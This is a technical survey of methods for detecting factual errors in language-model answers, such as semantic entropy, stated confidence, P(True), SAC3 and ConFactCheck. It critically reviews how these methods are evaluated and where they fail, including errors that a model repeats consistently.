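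Researchers tested semantic entropy on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who have a Wikipedia page but little other coverage online. They marked 45 of the claims as false by hand. Measured by AUROC, semantic entropy separated true claims from false ones better than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

This procedure asks about the claim directly, so each new answer has to address it. That avoids the problem in Chakrabarti's experiment, where long samples often never mentioned the claim being tested. However, the procedure adds the step of writing the questions, which the researchers name as the main source of errors. The test was also small, covering 150 claims from one model.

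### Asking for a percentage

A user can also ask the model how confident it is. In an early paper, *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), researchers trained a model to state its confidence after answering an arithmetic problem, for example "Confidence: 59%". They also tried words in place of numbers. Labels from "lowest" to "highest" worked very slightly worse than names with no natural order, such as "john" and "sam". The model had apparently learned from training what each label stood for, without relying on the label's ordinary meaning.

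Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, used finished chat models without further training. In the simplest version, they ask the model for an answer and the probability that it is right. In another, they ask for several guesses with a probability for each, and take the most probable guess as the model's answer. In a third, they ask for a phrase such as "almost certain" or "likely", which they convert to a number using a survey of 123 people.

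The table gives calibration errors for the ChatGPT model of mid-2023. Calibration error summarises the gap between confidence and accuracy across bands of answers with similar confidence, so lower is better. SciQ contains science exam questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions on which many people hold false beliefs.

| Source of the confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
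| Share of ten samples that agree | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| P(True) | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| Stated percentage, one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Stated percentage, four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |

Asking the model for four guesses helped most. Tian and colleagues compare this with a psychology finding that people become less overconfident if they consider alternatives before they answer.

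Asking ChatGPT to state its confidence as a percentage mainly gave more realistic numbers, and hardly changed how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. Tian and colleagues also measured how accurate the remaining answers were as they discarded the least confident ones. On TriviaQA, this score was 0.869 when confidence was based on agreement between samples and 0.879 when ChatGPT stated a percentage. On SciQ, the scores were 0.752 and 0.744.

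All four methods did far worse on TruthfulQA than on TriviaQA. A model that has learned a popular misconception is likely to repeat it across samples and state high confidence in it.

Newer models are still overconfident. *From Conversation to Evaluation* (2025) found the same problem on questions about software development that Wei and colleagues had found on SimpleQA. Small models can be much worse. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state close to the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. If nearly every answer has the same score, most pairs of one right and one wrong answer are tied, and the AUROC can't be far from 0.5.

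ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 leading models 200 private multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, where 1 stands for right and 0 for wrong. A model that states 90% adds 0.01 to the average if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states its confidence honestly. The questions cover spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, looking up words and things nobody could know, so the result may not carry over to ordinary facts.

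Kim and colleagues tried the SimpleQA confidence prompt on models from several developers and found that all of them often gave wrong answers with high confidence. When a model wrote that it didn't know, its stated confidence was almost always near zero, so the number added little information beyond the wording of the reply.

### P(True)

With P(True), the model also judges its own answer, but the score is a token probability instead of a percentage the model writes. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), introduced the method. The model first answers a question. A second prompt then repeats the question, presents the answer as a "proposed answer" and offers two options, (A) True and (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model gives to A as the next token.

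When the prompt contained nothing else, P(True) was typically close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues improved it in two ways.

The first was to put up to 20 examples in the prompt, each marked true or false. This mainly improved calibration, and did less to separate true claims from false ones. It also brings in some outside knowledge, because someone has to know which examples are true.

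The second was to show the model some of its other answers. Suppose the question is who was the third US president, and five sampled answers are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington. The prompt lists all five as "brainstormed ideas" and asks whether James Monroe is correct. This clearly improved the model's judgments of short answers and helped less with long ones. The method is partly a consistency check, since the list shows that Jefferson came up twice and Monroe once.

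Kadavath and colleagues tested models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that P(True) also improved with size. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were more accurate than answers overall, and the gap was wider for larger models. But models of every size judged a smaller model's answers more accurately than their own. A likely reason is that a model's own mistakes seem plausible to it.

### Whose answer is it?

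Most of these tests used base models, which receive only a stream of text, with no labels showing who wrote what. In chat models, special markers separate the user's messages from the assistant's. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested whether these labels affect a self-check. They gave six open models a question and an answer, put the answer in either the assistant's message or the user's, and asked how likely it was to be correct.

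The models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. The average difference was 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with a stated percentage and 27 with words such as "high" and "very low". Moving the answer into the user's message before asking the model to judge it is therefore an easy way to reduce overconfidence.

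The experiment probably makes this remedy look more effective than it would be in practice. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and asked about all four options in turn, so three quarters of the answers were wrong. In such a set, lowering confidence in every answer improves calibration, but an equal drop for right and wrong answers would not help a user tell them apart. The model also would not have chosen many of the answers in the assistant's message.

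### Rephrasing the question

A model may give the same wrong answer every time someone repeats a question, but a different answer when the question is reworded. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, asked ChatGPT three times whether 3691 is a prime number, which it is. ChatGPT said no each time, giving either 7 and 13 or 7 and 19 as divisors. When they asked whether 3691's only factors were itself and one, ChatGPT correctly said yes.

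SAC3 turns this into a check:

1. The model writes ten questions that mean the same as the original.
2. It compares each one with the original and discards any with a different meaning.
3. It answers each of the remaining questions once.
4. For each one, it judges whether the new question and answer together mean the same as the original question and answer. The score is the share that don't.

Step 4 compares question-answer pairs because the answers alone can mislead. For example, answering "no" to "Is 3691 prime?" makes the same claim as answering "yes" to "Can any other number divide 3691?"

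The table shows AUROC multiplied by 100 for GPT-3.5. Both methods used about ten further answers. The senator questions ask whether a given state ever had a senator who went to a given college.

| Question set | Repeating the question | Rephrasing it |
|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 65.9 | 99.4 |
| Senators | 56.1 | 99.7 |
| HotpotQA | 74.2 | 81.3 |
| NQ-Open | 70.5 | 77.2 |

The near-perfect results in the first two rows come from a test that was unusually easy to pass. Every number in the first set was prime, so the right answer was always yes, and in the second set it was always no. The researchers also wrote the wrong answers themselves by reversing the right ones. A model that answered yes to every rephrased question about primes would get a perfect score without knowing any arithmetic. In a version with only wrong answers, rephrasing exposed 97% of the false claims about senators with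 GPT-3.5 but 62% with GPT-4.

In the last two rows, which are more informative, GPT-3.5 wrote the answers and people marked them. Rephrasing the question added about 7 points, which suggests that some repeated errors depend on the wording. The check will still miss an error that the model repeats under every rewording.

Zhang and colleagues also put the questions to a second model. When that model was Guanaco-33B, a larger open model, the score from its answers alone was 88.0 on HotpotQA but only 72.7 on NQ-Open, where rephrasing had reached 77.2. A second model has learned from different text and can supply facts that the first one lacks, so this is not strictly a self-check.

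### Asking again about names and dates

A long answer contains many details that a check could test separately. *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) proposes ConFactCheck, a method that asks the model about each detail. The paper's example is the false sentence "Argentina won the World Cup in the years 1978, 1986 and 2006."

1. Software marks the names, dates and numbers, here "Argentina", "World Cup" and "1978, 1986 and 2006".
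2. A small language model writes a question for each one, with that detail as the answer.
3. The model under test answers each question once, at low temperature.
4. GPT-4.1-mini judges whether each new answer matches the original. Here the years don't match, because the new answer gives 2022 as the third.
5. For the details that match, a statistical test looks at the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens. If they are too similar, the model was unsure, and the check flags the detail anyway.

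A sentence's score is the share of its details that the check flagged. Unlike SelfCheckGPT, the method doesn't need many random samples. It assumes that short, direct questions draw out a model's knowledge better than long answers do. This fits the finding by Obaid ul Islam and colleagues that models usually do better on short questions.

Gupta and colleagues tested two small models on four datasets and used the area under the precision-recall curve as the measure. One dataset, WikiBio, is the set of GPT-3 biographies from the SelfCheckGPT test, and the other three contain short questions.

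| Model and method | NQ-Open | HotpotQA | WebQA | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SelfCheckGPT prompt | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ConFactCheck | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SelfCheckGPT prompt | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ConFactCheck | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

Neither method does better on every part of the test. SelfCheckGPT does better on the biographies, the only long texts, where one might expect separate questions to help most.

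The scores are also hard to judge without the chance levels, which the paper's table leaves out. For the biographies, chance is 0.73. For the other sets, it equals the share of wrong answers, which depends on the model. Three other small models in the same paper got 46% to 50% of the WebQA questions wrong. If Llama was similar, its score of 0.54 with SelfCheckGPT is little better than random ranking would get.

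Gupta and colleagues also tried asking about random words from the answer instead of names and dates. This worked nearly as well, and slightly better for Llama on WebQA (0.68 versus 0.66), so the benefit may come from asking several specific questions rather than from choosing the most important facts. Step 5 mattered more, raising Llama's score on the three question sets by 0.04 to 0.10, though Qwen's by only 0.01 to 0.03. Users of many commercial models can't run Step 5 because it needs token probabilities.

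### Answers, sentences, claims and words

The methods differ in how much text one score covers. The sentence about Argentina contains two correct years and one wrong one, so it shows what a reader could learn from each kind of score.

| Unit | Methods | Result for the sentence about Argentina |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | Semantic entropy, stated confidence, P(True), SAC3 | One score for the answer, which may mix all three years |
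| Sentence | SelfCheckGPT | One score for the sentence |
| Claim | Semantic entropy for biographies | A separate score for each of the three wins |
| Name, date or number | ConFactCheck | A flag on "1978, 1986 and 2006" |
| Word or token | SelfCheckGPT's rarest word, *SelfCheck-Eval* | A high score for "2006" |

A single score for a whole sentence or passage can hide a small mistake. For example, a model asked whether a sampled response supports a sentence may overlook one wrong year if the sentence is mostly right. Alansari and Luqman report that methods based on self-consistency struggle with subtle factual errors.

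Counting words is the most precise in one sense, because the score points to a single word. *SelfCheck-Eval*, a later method, estimates the probability of each word in the answer from the samples:

p(word) = (count + 1) ÷ (total words + size of the vocabulary)

Suppose the main answer and its samples contain 2,000 words, 300 of them distinct. If "1978" occurs 21 times and "2006" once, their probabilities are 22/2,300 and 2/2,300, so "2006" looks much more suspicious. An unusual but harmless word, such as "triumphed" where the samples have "won", would look just as suspicious. To reduce this problem, *SelfCheck-Eval* adds the probabilities of words with nearly the same meaning.

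Splitting a text into smaller units also removes context. ConFactCheck sometimes produces questions like "Who was the building named after?", which the model can't answer reliably because the question doesn't identify the building.

Researchers also have to label answers as right or wrong at the same level of detail as the check. Gupta and colleagues describe a reply that correctly named the Eisenhower Executive Office Building in Washington but dated it to 1952, although it was built between 1871 and 1888. ConFactCheck flagged the year, but the test counted this as a false alarm because the question had asked only for the building's name.

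## How well do self-checks detect errors, and can the test results be trusted?

To test a detector, researchers must first mark each answer right or wrong. Most tests have too many answers to mark by hand, so a program marks them, and its mistakes affect every detector's score. *The Illusion of Progress*, the 2025 re-evaluation of detection methods, found that a common way of marking answers had made several detectors look much better than they were.

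### Marking answers by shared words

Many earlier tests used ROUGE, a measure designed for summaries. One version, ROUGE-L, looks for the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the model's answer and in the reference answer. If the series has L words, then:

precision = L ÷ number of words in the model's answer

recall = L ÷ number of words in the reference answer

ROUGE-L = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

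The usual rule counts an answer as wrong if its ROUGE score is below 0.3. Suppose the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference answer is "1813". If a model replies "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813", only one of the twelve words matches. Precision is 1/12, recall is 1 and the score is 0.15, so the answer counts as wrong. If the right answer is "24 episodes" and the model says "23 episodes", the score is 0.5, so the answer counts as right.

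When the reference is a single word, a correct answer of n words scores 2/(n + 1), so even a correct answer counts as wrong if it has six or more words.

The researchers told the models to answer as briefly as possible, but Mistral-7B often gave longer answers. On NQ-Open, ROUGE marked 7.8% of its answers right, while GPT-4o-mini, which judged them by meaning, marked 39.0% right. When the prompt included five examples of short answers, the figures were closer, at 20.9% and 35.8%.

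Three people then marked 200 of Mistral's answers. They agreed with about 40% of ROUGE's "wrong" verdicts and 74% of GPT-4o-mini's. Both methods found 96% of the answers that people considered wrong. (The paper's text describes ROUGE as precise but likely to miss errors, which is the reverse of its own table.)

The researchers chose these 200 answers to include many on which the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE performs better in general than the 40% suggests. On the full question sets, GPT-4o-mini also marked as wrong 73% of the Llama-3.1-8B answers that ROUGE marked wrong, and 63% of the Mistral answers.

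### How the detectors' scores changed

The table shows each detector's average AUROC on three question sets, first with ROUGE's labels and then with GPT-4o-mini's. The prompts contained no example answers. EigenScore measures how much the hidden states differ between sampled answers.

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, GPT-4o-mini | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
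| Token probabilities | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Length of the answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

When ROUGE was used to label answers as right or wrong, assuming that longer answers were more likely to be wrong beat every real detector, because ROUGE had marked so many long answers as wrong. That advantage disappeared with better labels.

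The paper's most quoted figure is a 45.9% fall in AUROC, for token probabilities with Mistral on NQ-Open. The score fell from 0.852 to 0.584, which is a drop of 31%, but the paper gets 45.9% by dividing the difference by the new, lower score. Neither percentage is very informative, because guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Measured from 0.5, the detector lost about three quarters of its apparent advantage over guessing.

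Wrong answers tend to be longer, so length helps somewhat in detecting them. When the prompt included example answers, the average length of ten samples had an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, close to the 0.773 and 0.732 for semantic entropy. For Mistral, length clearly beat token probabilities (0.635). Few papers on detectors include this comparison, although counting words is easy and a detector that can't beat the count is hardly worth running.

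The new labels are also imperfect because they count refusals as hallucinations. When the prompt included example answers, Llama declined to answer 924 of the 4,150 SQuAD questions. Part of each detector's score therefore reflects how well it spots refusals, which readers can recognize without a detector.

Ordinary marking errors usually make a detector look worse. If they are unrelated to the detector's scores, then

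measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (1 − a − b)

where a is the share of "wrong" labels that are mistaken and b is the share of "right" labels that are mistaken. If the true AUROC is 0.80, a is 20% and b is 5%, the test will report 0.725. ROUGE had the opposite effect on some detectors because its mistakes depended on length, and so did their scores.

### Sixteen detectors on the same answers

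Even with good labels, results from different papers are hard to compare, because each paper tends to use its own models, prompts and questions. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 detectors on the same answers across 17 datasets, which cover summaries, mathematics, computer code and the use of software tools as well as questions. The four main models were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Detectors that compare samples received five samples per question, and GPT-4o-mini graded the answers. Unlike *The Illusion of Progress*, this test left out refusals.

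The table gives the range of AUROCs across the four models. SAPLMA is a probe that Li and colleagues trained on marked answers from each dataset.

| Detector | Average of eight question sets | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model | 0.63–0.74 | 0.83–0.92 | 0.66–0.67 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59–0.66 | 0.71–0.79 | 0.54–0.60 |
| Stated confidence | 0.62–0.68 | 0.58–0.83 | 0.59–0.71 |
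| Model's verdict on its own answer | 0.68–0.77 | 0.76–0.88 | 0.55–0.60 |
| Token probabilities | 0.67–0.76 | 0.76–0.91 | 0.56–0.69 |
| SAPLMA (trained probe) | 0.74–0.81 | 0.83–0.92 | 0.75–0.86 |

The average in the first column is a poor guide to factual errors. Two of the eight datasets are multiple choice, and several others supply a passage that contains the answer. TriviaQA and TruthfulQA are more relevant because the model has to answer from memory.

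On TriviaQA, SelfCheckGPT did about as well as the probe without training on marked answers. It did much worse on TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit popular misconceptions. The probe's advantage there may come partly from its training, which used other TruthfulQA questions with marked answers. The TruthfulQA test was also small. With Llama-3.2-3B, it had 154 answers, and the 95% confidence interval for SelfCheckGPT's score ran from 0.57 to 0.76.

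Token probabilities did better than SelfCheckGPT on average across the eight sets with every model, and they don't require the model to generate extra answers. SelfCheckGPT did better on TriviaQA with every model, though only by about a point for the two Llama models.

Li and colleagues stress that no family of detectors performed best everywhere. With Llama-3.2-3B, methods that read only text averaged 0.661 across all the datasets, those that read probabilities averaged 0.665, and those that read hidden states averaged 0.659. But the methods that read hidden states differed widely among themselves, with one averaging 0.57 and another 0.75. For each of the four models, a trained probe had the highest overall average. But all these probes had been trained on the dataset they were tested on, and Orgad and colleagues found that probes often do badly on unfamiliar datasets.

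### Scores close to chance

Many of the low AUROCs in this comparison are inflated. When a detector gave right answers higher risk scores than wrong ones, Li and colleagues reversed its scores, so an AUROC of 0.42 would appear as 0.58, and none of the published figures is below 0.5. Someone using a self-check on new questions has no marked answers, so they can't tell whether the scores need reversing.

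The reversal matters most in small tests. One coding test for Llama-3.2-3B had only 33 answers. With so few answers, a detector that assigned random scores would often get a result well above or below 0.5, and after the reversal its average would be nearly 0.6.

Some of the question sets may be just as small. All the scores for Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA are multiples of 1/128, which suggests that the test compared only 64 pairs of answers, each with one wrong and one right. The model's check of its own answer scored 0.969 on this set, which raised the check's average from 0.74 over the other seven sets to 0.77 over all eight.

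Reversed scores, where a detector rates right answers as riskier than wrong ones, can also be a real result. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detectors on 600 answers from four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Asking the model to evaluate its own answer gave an AUROC of 0.688, and comparing five samples gave 0.638. Semantic entropy and two other methods gave reversed scores.

These methods may still work on some kinds of questions. Cherif combined answers from three subject areas whose error rates differed by a factor of up to 37. If a detector gives low scores to all the answers in the area where most are wrong, its scores will look reversed overall, even if it ranks the answers within each area correctly.

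### Why semantic entropy did badly

In Farquhar and colleagues' own tests, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, well above its averages of 0.59 to 0.66 across eight datasets in *OpenHalDet*. Some later tests overlap enough to help explain the difference. One comes from *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, by Spotify researchers Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025). The table uses their figures for the version of semantic entropy that counts answers.

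| Model and questions | Test | Samples | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | *The Illusion of Progress* | 10 | 0.832 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | Li and colleagues | 5 | 0.709 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TriviaQA | Ciosek and colleagues | 5 | 0.775 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TriviaQA | Li and colleagues | 5 | 0.791 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SVAMP (school maths) | Ciosek and colleagues | 5 | 0.860 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SVAMP (school maths) | Li and colleagues | 5 | 0.530 |

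Using five samples instead of ten probably lowered the AUROC only slightly. When Ciosek and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B on NQ-Open, the AUROC rose from 0.640 with two samples to 0.732 with five, but a sixth sample added less than 0.01.

Differences in labelling can't explain much of the first gap either. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both tests. The tests treated refusals differently, but Llama declined only 39 of 3,842 questions in *The Illusion of Progress*.

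Li and colleagues also used a different entailment model because the usual one didn't run on their system. This may have hurt some results, but the replacement worked well enough for Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA.

For the mathematics problems, the most likely cause is how the method handled long answers. Li and colleagues weighted each sample by its total probability, apparently without adjusting for length. If two solutions have log-probabilities of −20 and −30, the first is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable and gets almost all the weight. The entropy is then close to zero even if the solutions reach different results. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this by first averaging each answer's log-probabilities over its tokens.

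The prompt also asked for step-by-step solutions. Two solutions can reach the same number by different steps without either implying the other, and the method would then treat them as different answers.

Multiple-choice questions may have caused a similar problem. For SelfCheckGPT, Li and colleagues replaced an answer such as "B" with the text of that option so the entailment model had something to compare, but they don't mention doing this for semantic entropy.

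None of this fully explains the gap for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, but it suggests that the low averages are due to this version of semantic entropy at least as much as to the idea behind it. Ciosek and colleagues marked answers by word overlap, so their figures also call for caution.

### Do the results apply to larger models?

The models in these comparisons are small by current standards, and all have published weights.

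Li and colleagues ran seven of their datasets with Llama-3.3-70B. On all seven, the model's verdict on its own answer scored higher than SelfCheckGPT, which compares several sampled answers. On TriviaQA, switching from the 8-billion-parameter Llama to the 70B model lowered the verdict's score from 0.878 to 0.858 and SelfCheckGPT's from 0.920 to 0.720. SelfCheckGPT may have dropped more because a larger model repeats its wrong answers more often, but the experiment didn't test this.

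For leading models, the two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues tried on SimpleQA allows a rough estimate. It caught about 68% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors and rejected about 14% of its correct answers. For a check that gives only a yes or a no,

AUROC = (1 + share of errors caught − share of correct answers flagged) ÷ 2

which gives 0.77 for Gemini. The same calculation gives about 0.77 for GPT-5, 0.71 for Grok 4 and 0.63 for Claude Opus 4.5. These are similar to the scores of the small models, even though the check used only two answers. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may differ.

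### Mathematics and other languages

SelfCheckGPT works on only some mathematics problems. In *OpenHalDet*, the entailment version averaged between 0.61 and 0.81 on two sets of school problems, depending on the model. On TheoremQA, which requires theorems from mathematics and science, it scored 0.50 to 0.56, close to guessing. A version that measures sentence similarity scored higher on TheoremQA, at 0.59 to 0.74.

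The scoring rule may explain the difference. In the entailment version, Li and colleagues scored each answer by its most contradicted sentence. A long solution is likely to contain at least one sentence that other solutions seem to contradict, even when its result is right.

Another problem is that models know fewer facts in some languages. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) translated factual questions from English into German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. When asked for the capital of Irion County, Texas, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model correctly answered "Mertzon" in English and German but named other places in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu.

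The next table shows averages over four models (7 to 70 billion parameters) for questions about capitals. The detector is a probe that reads the output of the model's attention, and its AUROC is multiplied by 100. Figures marked ≈ are calculated from published percentage changes.

| Language | Correct answers (%) | Probe trained on the same language | Probe trained only on English | Probe trained on all five |
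|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77 | 80 | 80 | 78 |
| German | ≈64 | 74 | ≈62 | 72 |
| Hindi | ≈32 | 70 | ≈54 | 68 |
| Bengali | ≈28 | 71 | ≈56 | 71 |
| Urdu | ≈26 | 70 | ≈52 | 67 |

The models lost about two thirds of their accuracy in Urdu, but a probe trained on Urdu still worked fairly well. A probe trained only on English was almost useless on Urdu. Using a probe in a new language therefore requires answers in that language marked as right or wrong.

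Datta and colleagues summarise the contrast with a ratio that makes detection look more robust than it is. They divide the change in accuracy by the change in AUROC and take the base-10 logarithm. For a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on capitals in Bengali, the result is 1.71, because accuracy fell by about 51 points while another probe's AUROC changed by only one. With about 500 test questions per language, that one-point change could easily have been two or three by chance, which would greatly reduce the ratio.

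The score expected from random guessing also differs between the two measures. For AUROC it is 50, so a fall from 80 to 70 removes a third of the probe's advantage over guessing.

Datta and colleagues report that the probes beat SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy in every language. However, the probes learned from labeled answers, and the two self-checks were simplified. SelfCheckGPT counted words, and semantic entropy grouped answers by a similarity score instead of an entailment model, so the result doesn't show how well the usual versions would work in Bengali or Urdu.

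### The cost of extra answers

Comparing samples takes much longer than reading the probabilities of a single answer. Li and colleagues timed the detectors on one graphics processor, using Llama-3.2-3B and batches of up to 100 questions:

| Detector | Extra answers or verdicts per question | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0 | 4.5 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 10.9 |
| Model's verdict on its own answer | 1 | 173.9 |
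| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model | 5 | 441.1 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 443.8 |

Generating the extra answers takes most of the time. Semantic entropy also has to compare the answers in pairs, and the number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 for five answers to 45 for ten. The entailment model may have to check each pair in both directions.

Using fewer samples saves time but makes the entropy less reliable. If two answers agree, the counting formula gives an entropy of 0, the same as if ten agree. Ciosek and colleagues deal with this by also considering meanings that the model could have given but didn't. They start from an assumption about how likely each meaning is and update it as answers come in. If there are K possible meanings, the expected entropy is

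E = ψ(1 + Kα + N) − Σⱼ [(α + cⱼ) ÷ (Kα + N)] × ψ(α + cⱼ + 1)

Here N is the number of samples, cⱼ is how many of them have meaning j, and α sets the strength of the starting assumption. ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. With two possible meanings and α = 1, the expected entropy is 0.46 after two matching answers and 0.25 after ten, so ten matching answers count as stronger evidence than two.

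The full method adds three things:

1. It estimates how many meanings a question is likely to have from 200 other questions.
2. It uses the probability of each sampled text. If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9, all the other answers together have at most 0.1, so the entropy must be fairly low.
3. It keeps sampling until the estimate is precise enough, so that harder questions get more samples. (The printed rule has the inequality the wrong way round.)

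On average, this method matched the AUROC of ordinary semantic entropy with 41% fewer samples. It could even work with a single sample, scoring an AUROC of 0.731 for Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA. The counting method can only score 0.5 with one sample, because one answer always has an entropy of 0.

The saving Ciosek and colleagues report may be smaller with better labels. They marked answers by word overlap, which penalises long answers. Their method tends to rate long answers as more uncertain, because longer texts have lower total probabilities. Part of its success could therefore come from detecting long answers rather than wrong ones. The method also needs token probabilities.

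Another way to save computation is to run the more demanding checks only where they seem necessary. Cherif reports that choosing a detector for each question reduced computation by a factor of about 1.7 with little loss of quality.

### When most warnings are false alarms

A detector with a good AUROC can still give mostly false alarms if wrong answers are rare. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and a detector catches 80% of the wrong answers but also flags 20% of the right ones. It flags 80 wrong answers and 180 right ones, so only 80 of the 260 flags, or 31%, are correct. In general,

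share of flags that are correct = c × w ÷ [c × w + f × (1 − w)]

where w is the share of answers that are wrong, c is the share of wrong answers caught and f is the share of right answers flagged. The table applies the same detector to 1,000 answers from models with different error rates.

| Wrong answers | Errors flagged | Right answers flagged | Flags that are correct | Errors among unflagged answers |
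|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 80% | 20% |
| 100 | 80 | 180 | 31% | 2.7% |
| 40 | 32 | 192 | 14% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 8 | 198 | 4% | 0.3% |

The detector's AUROC is the same in every row. Tests of self-checks are often closer to the first row, because they use hard questions and small models. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Mistral got 61% of NQ-Open questions wrong, even with the better labels. Gemini 4 Argon's results on AA-Omniscience are closer to the third row.

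This example also assumes a better detector than a typical self-check. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, catching 80% of errors with 20% false alarms requires an AUROC of about 0.88. With an AUROC of 0.75, which is more typical of the self-checks tested here, a detector with the same false-alarm rate would catch only about 54% of errors. In the example with 100 wrong answers, 23% of its flags would be correct.

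Whether this is good enough depends on what happens to the flagged answers. If a person or a search program checks each one, the detector with the higher AUROC reduces the number of answers to check from 1,000 to 260 and still finds 80 of the 100 errors. If the software withholds every flagged answer, users lose 180 correct answers to avoid 80 wrong ones.

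## Which errors do self-checks miss?

A detector's AUROC averages over every kind of wrong answer in a test, so it may be fairly high even if the detector recognises one kind almost perfectly and another not at all. Tan, Sun and colleagues (*Too Consistent to Detect*, 2025) therefore tested detectors separately on wrong answers that change from sample to sample and those that stay the same.

### The same wrong answer every time

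Whenever a model's greedy answer was wrong, the researchers sampled 15 more answers at temperature 0.5 and used an entailment model to compare their meanings with that of the greedy answer. The error counted as self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the greedy answer, and as inconsistent otherwise. The questions came from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science exam questions. For each kind of error, the researchers built a test set with equal numbers of wrong and right answers.

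The table gives the range of AUROCs for four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on the two question sets.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

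Semantic entropy misses self-consistent errors almost by definition. It used ten samples at the same temperature, and an answer that came up 15 times out of 15 will usually come up ten times out of ten, making the entropy as low as possible. Some correct answers vary, so they look riskier than the errors. If every self-consistent error and 90% of the correct answers score zero, the AUROC is 0.45, because 90% of the pairs of an error and a correct answer are tied and the rest are in the wrong order.

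The results for P(True) and the probes are stronger evidence, because neither method counts how often answers agree. P(True) lost 0.12 on average, and the probe trained on the same question set lost 0.10. So self-consistent errors also look more like true answers in the model's hidden states and in its own verdicts. Both methods still did better than chance in every test, so they can add information that repeated sampling can't.

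The number of errors that count as self-consistent depends on the temperature. Suppose a model chooses between two one-word answers and gives the wrong one a probability of 90% at temperature 1. The chance that 15 samples all give the wrong answer is 21%. At temperature 0.5, the probability of the wrong answer rises to 98.8%, and the chance that all 15 samples are wrong rises to 83%. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, so their version of semantic entropy might have caught some of the errors that Tan and colleagues count as self-consistent.

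### Larger models, reasoning and repeated errors

Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in five Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

A self-check can score worse on a better model if a larger share of that model's errors are self-consistent. Suppose semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.90 on inconsistent errors and 0.45 on self-consistent ones. If a small model makes 30 inconsistent and 10 self-consistent errors, the AUROC for all its errors is about 0.79. If a larger model makes 10 of each, the AUROC is about 0.68, even though it makes half as many errors. A shift like this might explain SelfCheckGPT's much lower score with the larger Llama model in *OpenHalDet*.

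Agreement among repeated answers was also a poor guide to accuracy in a test of GPT-4.1, a leading OpenAI model of early 2025. Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) analysed runs by 53 members of a graduate course, who sampled 50 answers per question at temperature 1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, GPT-4.1 chose the same option at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. That option was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave consistent answers less often but was about as accurate.

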